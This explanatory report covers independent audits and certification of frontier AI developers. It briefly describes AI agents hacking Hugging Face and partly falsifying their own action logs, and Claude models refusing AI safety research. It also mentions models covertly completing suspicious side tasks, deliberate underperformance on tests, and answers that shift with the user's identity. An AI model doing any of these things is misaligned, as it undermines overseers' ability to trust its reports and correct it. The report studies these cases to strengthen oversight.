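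The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. Those agents made errors that took some time to catch and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, but they thought they could not have done the job in the time available without AI. Many future audits will probably also need AI and be unable to rule out that it misled the auditors.

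OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation into how its agents hacked Hugging Face. The investigators could not examine its safeguards, its response to the attack, or how training had produced the behaviour. In July, METR had called for independent researchers to investigate that last question after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the formal window opened on 26 June. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's own report to learn of warning signs weeks before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described.

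A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should compel it after serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. They seem to have got good answers to the questions they were allowed to ask, but investigators who cannot ask why a system was badly built would be little help in preventing the next incident.

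OpenAI said that the outside assessment informed its own analysis and that it had also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The investigators could not say whether any of OpenAI's remedies worked because the remedies were outside the scope of their investigation.

### Testing before release

Governments also have testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the UK institute's tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had improved significantly. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR objected that the improvement meant little without an analysis of its cause. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the explanation is still not public.

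Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model and asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR later used a similar checklist with Anthropic. The questions include whether the developer has trained the model to conceal an ability or has ever seen it underperform on purpose. Such a checklist takes very little work compared with months of testing. Its weakness is that the developer fills it in, so METR tried to interview employees separately.

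*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* checked Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk. The reviewers agreed that the model was probably below the company's threshold. They also warned that this level of testing would probably be too shallow for stronger models, especially as the time available before each release shrinks.

### Models that respond to who is asking

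All of these tests assume that a model treats the tester much as it would treat anyone else. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes a Transluce experiment from August 2026 that measured how far this is true. The researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities, a quarter of them famous people in AI, and compared the answers with those for ordinary Americans.

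With a famous AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It scored other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Its rate of outright refusals was about the same.

Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its predicted actions fell by five points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. Askell's identity lowered the confidence of 22 of the 24 models tested, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

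A shift of one or two points would not overturn most test results, and Zhong and colleagues saw nothing obviously harmful in the cases they tried. The larger individual effects are more worrying for auditors. If a model responds less suspiciously to a particular safety researcher, that researcher's tests will make its safeguards look weaker than they are for the public. More suspicious responses could make them look stronger. Many tests also use invented names and companies, so they would miss behaviour that depends on recognising a real person.

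Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces in the Askell tests, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. An auditor could run the same test under several identities and compare the results instead of relying on the reasoning. Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that auditors should also sample a model's behavior when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced, because sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both tests and samples of real conversations, since each covers a weakness of the other.

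### Too few reviewers and too little time

The review teams are small. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's group at Anthropic has six people, and OpenAI's investigators numbered three. Both groups fell far short of Chiodo's standard of matching the development team role for role.

Money may not be the main obstacle, at least for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. METR cannot quickly turn that money into experienced reviewers, and it also has to protect what those reviewers learn. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

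Models change faster than reviewers can publish. On 8 May, METR (2026) released its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later. A review this late can still improve the developer's next report, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model.

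Evaluators are also running out of tests hard enough for the newest models. METR had a limited period in March 2026 to examine an early version of Mythos Preview. It measured the model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes such tasks half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported an estimate of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A range that wide would make it hard to tell whether the next model was twice as capable or only slightly better.

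### What came only from non-public access

Outsiders could have raised many of METR's objections using published documents. Anthropic had published the five employees' original answers, for example, and anyone could point out that 16 people is a small sample. Transluce did not need a developer's internal files either.

The missing survey answer came from inside Anthropic, as did the evidence that the company had put more pressure on its models' reasoning than it first thought. The count of 700 attacking agents and the account of their motives depended on OpenAI's private records. Anthropic had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but it then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that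 ability, and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research is the clearest example of how a public report can differ from a private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but only someone with the private report could see how close to two the estimate was.

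## Standards and certificates

METR judged that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had written that threshold, but METR had little alternative to using it. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no audit criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough to use.

An auditor can check whether a developer has kept its own promises, which are usually in its safety framework. A management-system standard instead describes how any organisation should run itself, including who is responsible for a risk and what staff must record. A performance requirement applies to the AI system, which must achieve a certain result in a test, much as a car must stop within a certain distance.

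Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model will help with biological weapons, and to have a safety committee review the results before release. Testers using fairly ordinary methods get dangerous help in 30 of 100 attempts. The committee reads the results, decides that rival models are about as bad, records the risk as accepted and approves the release. The developer has kept its promises. It would probably also satisfy a management-system auditor, because a named person was responsible for the risk, the committee met, and the minutes explain its decision. A requirement that no more than one attempt in 100 succeed would have stopped the release.

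Performance requirements are much harder to write. Somebody has to choose the number, the skill of the attackers and how long they get. Brundage and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to chase a measure once it becomes a target. A developer that knew the 100 attacks could train its model to resist those and little else. Standards bodies also typically take years to update a standard, while AI abilities change within months. It is easier to agree that a company should have a risk process than on what that process must achieve, and existing standards reflect this.

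### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls it AI's first global trust mark.

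Companies are inspected by private certification bodies that they hire, not by ISO. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies. An online guide, *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), describes a two-stage audit. In Stage 1, the auditors decide whether the company is ready. In Stage 2, they check whether it does what its documents describe. They work mainly from its "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has adopted and gives its reasons for leaving out others. A panel that took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the company.

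The certificate is valid for three years. During that time, auditors carry out lighter surveillance audits. They always review the company's checks on itself and its corrections, and they give special attention to AI systems added since Stage 2. An AI incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit.

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, but the certificates cover different things. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance* reports that AWS announced certification of four services in November 2024, Anthropic followed in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained certification in 2025 for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the company's cloud platform, its Workspace software and the Gemini app. Gauthier and Leist write in *IBM becomes first major open-source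 AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system behind its Granite language models. According to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, OpenAI claims on its security page that its certificate covers its consumer and business products and models.

Buyers need to read the scope of a certificate as well as the name on it. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from an internal research model, which a certificate for commercial products may not cover.

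Even within its scope, the standard does not mandate specific AI controls, as Google Cloud acknowledges, so two certified companies could have very different safeguards against misuse. Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation of a framework that includes rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. An auditor can confirm that a company has such a testing process without judging whether the results are good enough. Bologa points out that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

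The certificate is still useful, because a developer that cannot name the person responsible for a serious risk probably isn't managing that risk. But the certificate is better evidence that a company is organised than that its model is safe.

### AEF-1 and the conduct of evaluators

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for those who test AI models. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate their contracts one at a time and keep the terms confidential. Sometimes the public cannot find out who tested a model, which makes it easy for a developer to shop around for a lenient evaluator.

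Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators should be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as failure, instead of just confirming that the developer's tests work. Their reports should name them and state the scope, the limits on their access and any restrictions on what they could publish. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to check published assessments against these conditions.

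METR's reviews of Anthropic already disclosed much of this, such as the company's right to veto publication. Disclosure helps readers discount a weak test, but it does not make the test stronger. AEF-1 also has no pass mark for the model, so an evaluator could follow it perfectly and still conclude that the model is dangerous.

Governments are working to improve the tests themselves. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives third-party evaluators guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects the guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

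### NIST and the European standards

The US government's main contribution is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It gives companies a common vocabulary and groups their work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, and there is no official certificate for following it. The Future of Life Institute criticised the framework in 2023 for letting a company "accept" a risk to other people, as the committee in the example did.

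NIST has also started work on a standard for testing AI. Its outline proposed a general framework without detailed recommendations on methods, because the methods were changing too fast. This is sensible, since a bad test could be hard to get rid of once it became an official standard. But auditors are unlikely to be able to use the resulting standard to decide whether 30 successful attacks out of 100 is too many.

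The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and the European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details in standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

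The first such standard, EN 18286, took effect in this way on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is another management-system standard, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" seems exaggerated. It does follow the law more closely than ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2026), the British standards body, notes that the AI Act requires providers to have a strategy for complying with the law, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore can't assume that it meets the European rules.

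The standards that would deal more directly with the systems themselves are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment only in May. The law firm CMS reported criticism that a smaller drafting group weakens consensus.

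People had already complained about who writes the standards and how much the public can see. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) added official pressure for more openness. According to an earlier Ombudsman document, the inquiry followed a complainant's questions to the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the drafting committee.

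The delay matters less than it would have a year ago, because legislators have postponed the high-risk duties through the law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Even then, these standards will mostly concern particular high-risk uses of AI. The Act covers general-purpose models separately, and the Commission has endorsed a code of practice for them.

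### When a model changes

A management-system certificate covers the organisation, so it can remain valid even if the developer replaces its model completely. This is convenient for the developer, but a customer who sees the certificate beside a new model may not realise that no auditor has examined that model. A certificate for a model's performance, by contrast, could be out of date after one update. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model may answer the same question differently after an update, under other settings, or by chance.

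To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when one of their stated conditions changes. Under this "live certification", the company would keep a current record of each condition and tell the auditor about planned changes. If a change was material, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. A simpler option is to give certificates short expiry dates. AIUC-1, an insurance-linked standard for AI agents, requires retesting every quarter.

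In aviation, a company must apply for an amended certificate if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products more often, sometimes every week, and nobody has settled which changes to an AI system should trigger a new assessment.

The easiest trigger for reassessment to check is a new version number, but it would miss a change to a filter outside the model. A trigger based on a rise in general ability would catch a more powerful model but could miss one that was no more capable and only easier to trick. A third option is to rerun a fixed set of attacks after every update and reassess the system if the results get worse. This measures what people care about, but chance variation in the results makes it less reliable than it sounds.

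Suppose 1% of attacks succeeded when the auditor issued the certificate. After each update, the developer runs 1,000 comparable attacks and expects about 10 to succeed. If 16 or more successes trigger a reassessment, a harmless update will cause a false alarm about 5% of the time, or two or three times a year for a product with weekly updates. An update that doubled the success rate to 2% would still go undetected about one time in six. Running more attacks would reduce both errors but cost more. Repeating known kinds of attack, however many times, would not reveal a weakness to a new kind, so the discovery of a new kind should probably trigger a reassessment even if the developer has changed nothing.

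### Audit washing

Critics worry that certificates will make dangerous systems look respectable. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that poorly defined audits could hide problems and help excuse harm. The term "audit-washing" comes from "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment.

The accounting scholar Michael Power described the underlying mechanism in *The Audit Society* in 1997. Auditors often find it hard to judge an organisation's work directly, so they examine its system for controlling the work. The organisation then puts effort into being easy to audit. In an AI company, a safety team might spend a month improving its risk register instead of testing the biology filter for weaknesses. The auditor would see a better register even though the model was no safer.

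Readers can also overestimate what an honest audit covers. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may audit, but this warning also applies to Schellman's own audits. Anthropic wrote that it hoped its ISO certificate would give the public further assurance of "our strong commitment to AI safety". The certificate supports only the conclusion that Anthropic has a system for managing risk and that an outsider has checked it.

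Older industries provide some evidence on whether management standards change behaviour. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that American chemical companies in Responsible Care, an industry programme that then had no outside audits, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American facilities certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, reduced their emissions faster than uncertified ones.

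These results suggest that a management standard can do some good if outsiders check compliance, so critics would be wrong to dismiss all such certificates as meaningless. But the researchers had emissions data to compare with the certificates. There is no comparable public measure of how dangerous an AI company's models are, which would also make audit washing hard to detect in AI. The first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates date only from 2024.

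### The example of electrical safety

Electrical safety testing is better evidence that certification can work. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing products in the United States in the 1890s with support from fire insurers. To certify a hair dryer, its engineers apply a high voltage between the live parts and the casing to test the insulation, and check that the dryer cuts off the current if it falls into water. Inspectors later visit the factory to check that the manufacturer is still making the product that passed. Since 1991, UL has required dryers to have protection against shock in water, whether they are switched on or off, and deaths from dryers falling into baths have become rare in the United States.

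Brundage and colleagues use UL to show that certification can work without a legal mandate, because manufacturers will pay for it if buyers avoid products that lack a trusted mark. The example is good evidence that certification need not be a paper exercise. It gives less support to ISO/IEC 42001, because UL tests the product itself, such as a hair dryer, while ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organization's management processes.

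The comparison also has limits. Engineers know how hair dryers can kill people, few people try to defeat the safety switch, and a dryer does not change after someone buys it. None of this is true of a frontier model. Even mature certification systems fail when the checking is weak. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

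Some parts of an AI developer's operation can be tested more like a hair dryer, with a fairly clear pass or fail. A tester could check whether a shutdown command stops every running agent, or whether an agent can alter the log of its own actions. A standard could require both tests without settling how to measure a model's overall danger. Tamper-proof logs would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, who had to work with records that agents had partly falsified.

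## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a simple pass-or-fail test, such as whether a shutdown command stops every agent, is useful only if the tester reports the result honestly. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client, and other companies will hear about it.

Suppose a developer can choose between two equally skilled audit firms that charge the same price. One failed three of its last ten clients and the other failed none. The developer has a reason to pick the second, so the lenient firm grows and the strict one shrinks or relaxes its standards, even if nobody offers a bribe. Adverse selection therefore puts careful auditors at a disadvantage, as it does careful developers when buyers can't recognise them.

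### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

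The rules already included several safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

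In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Each of the 233 plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not where they would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

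At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported that 93% met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings, which suggests that auditors who made up readings chose numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

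Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held up when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

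The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received all four at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work, and back-checks would achieve less if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Some false reporting also continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

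### What carries over to AI

The finding most relevant to AI is that firms that worked under both systems behaved differently depending on who chose and paid them, so it would be a mistake to rely on recruiting auditors of good character. Gujarat's old rules also suggest that certifying auditors and rotating them every few years is not enough if the client still chooses them.

Something similar seems to happen in richer, more sophisticated markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

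Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations can examine them in depth. A lottery among three evaluators is still possible, but each would soon know every developer well. The evaluators' staff may also hope to work for a developer later, and random assignment doesn't remove that motive.

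Measurement is a bigger problem. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by putting the same instrument in the same chimney. For the risk that people lose control of AI, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring it. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. METR's own analyses of how fast Anthropic is improving its models gave widely different answers. When honest analysts can differ that much, a back-check will not easily expose a dishonest one. Evaluators also cannot be paid for accuracy without a trusted figure to compare their results with.

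Parts of an AI audit could still be back-checked. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the evaluator's tests, or ask to see the records behind a random fifth of its claims. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeating tests could catch invented results, but an AI evaluator under pressure would more likely agree to a narrow scope or soften a conclusion, which repeated tests would not reveal.

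The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that could shut a plant down. An honest report about an AI developer will have less effect if nobody with power over the developer acts on it.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had just admitted to overstating its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, in accounts that Andersen had approved.

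In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept Enron. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

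Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have easily met a rule limiting the share of its revenue an auditor may earn from one client. The pressure fell on the partner in charge and his office, for whom Enron was enormously important. A team within a large audit firm can therefore be captured by its client even when the firm as a whole doesn't depend on that client.

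Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and by creating a board to oversee auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US financial markets regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers who prepare the accounts.

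### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The conflict was more direct at Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, so Boeing paid the salaries of the people who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change when they approved the plane. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A congressional investigation later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work said they perceived potential undue pressure.

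Delegation was only part of the failure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed. The group's members were government employees, but their independence did not help because they lacked the facts. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if the developer could choose which documents the evaluator saw.

The FAA also had reasons to delegate. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The people who best understood the plane worked for Boeing, just as most of the people who best understand frontier models work for their developers. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it.

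### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei's September commitment tries to address the problem of missing facts. He promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, comparing them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. One reason for having them, he admitted in his essay, is that although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

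The evaluators were to have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reported that Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. "Proprietary" could cover almost anything a company would rather not share.

The October announcement was more specific. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR team received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions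 and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms are a clear improvement on the veto that Anthropic held over METR's earlier reviews. But in its 5 November assessment, METR stated that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the October categories. METR had started that work in August, before the new terms, which may explain the difference. The next assessment will be a better test of how narrow the categories are in practice.

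Anthropic also set the condition that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic itself chose METR, so its commitment affects what the evaluator can see and publish more than it affects who hires the evaluator.

### Whether METR is independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would probably have to turn down the audit.

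Gyges also points to METR's financial links to AI companies. METR takes no cash from them but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in the company. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that METR would get the money, but admits to having no proof.

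METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Fortune covered the September essay under the headline *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), but Gyges points out that Anthropic could remove evaluators who annoyed it, which a bank cannot do to a government supervisor.

Edwards, the law professor, and Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, worry more about cultural capture. Chiodo described to Krywko how evaluators get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights, and end up working with people who are "almost your friends". The banking precedent supports them. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks, and its staff told him that supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors were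 public employees with legal powers that METR lacks.

METR answers some of these points. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and according to Bot Mutiny, it used the free tokens at Anthropic mostly to analyse data. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight", and called its work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors therefore gives METR a larger role than it used to claim.

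METR's record is also some evidence of independence. It published a view unfavourable to Anthropic, that the company's models might already have crossed one of its own warning thresholds. After hearing from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor wording changes and improvements to the methodology of their October review. But outsiders can't see criticisms that an evaluator left out because it was too friendly with the company. This is why financial auditors have rules about their relationships with clients instead of relying on their records.

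The objection about tokens seems the weakest, because an evaluator has to use the models and METR has raised tens of millions of dollars from other sources. The objection about dismissal is the strongest, since it would apply to any evaluator Anthropic chose, however distant its staff were from the industry.

Some on the political right and in the industry also criticize the evaluators' ties. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, while other critics object to their links with effective altruism. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work for METR. AI companies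 and safety officials say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to assessing models.

Friendship with a developer would make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong prior belief in AI catastrophe might make it too severe. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. An evaluator could be soft on the company it thinks most responsible and hard on that company's rivals, which would be worse than either bias alone. Publishing the evidence helps with both biases because readers who distrust the evaluator can check its reasoning.

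The White House accord asks companies to bring in independent auditors or evaluators, but Desai notes that it does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

### What each remedy would cost

METR already avoids one part of the conflict, since donors pay for its work. A central pool would do the same for evaluators that lack donors. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and an outside body would pay the evaluators. Funding is unlikely to be the obstacle, since auditing six companies once a year would cost $6 million if a moderately deep audit costs $1 million. In Gujarat, the central fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. AI evaluators are scarcer, and developers can outbid the pool for them, so the pool would have to pay well above what a nonprofit normally does.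 Whoever ran the pool would also gain influence over the evaluators. If the industry ran it, developers as a group would still be paying their own evaluators.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their auditors, which funding audits through donations would not. Anthropic has proposed something similar. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its policy framework would have evaluators rated and assigned to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping". The main drawback is that new evaluators lack their predecessors' knowledge of the company. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and a newcomer might need much of that time to learn how the company works. Each new team also increases the number of people who know the company's secrets. Assigning evaluators for two or three years would reduce both problems, but would give them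 more time to become friends with the company's staff. With only a few qualified organisations, excluding those with a conflict of interest could leave none to assign.

A limit on the share of revenue an auditor can earn from one client would work badly for AI. The international ethics code for accountants treats a listed client that provides more than 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. An AI evaluator with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay under that limit, which would mean working for most of the American frontier industry. A second specialist evaluator could hardly survive under the same rule. The limit would favour large consultancies with many other customers, but the Andersen case shows that a firm's size does little to protect its independence.

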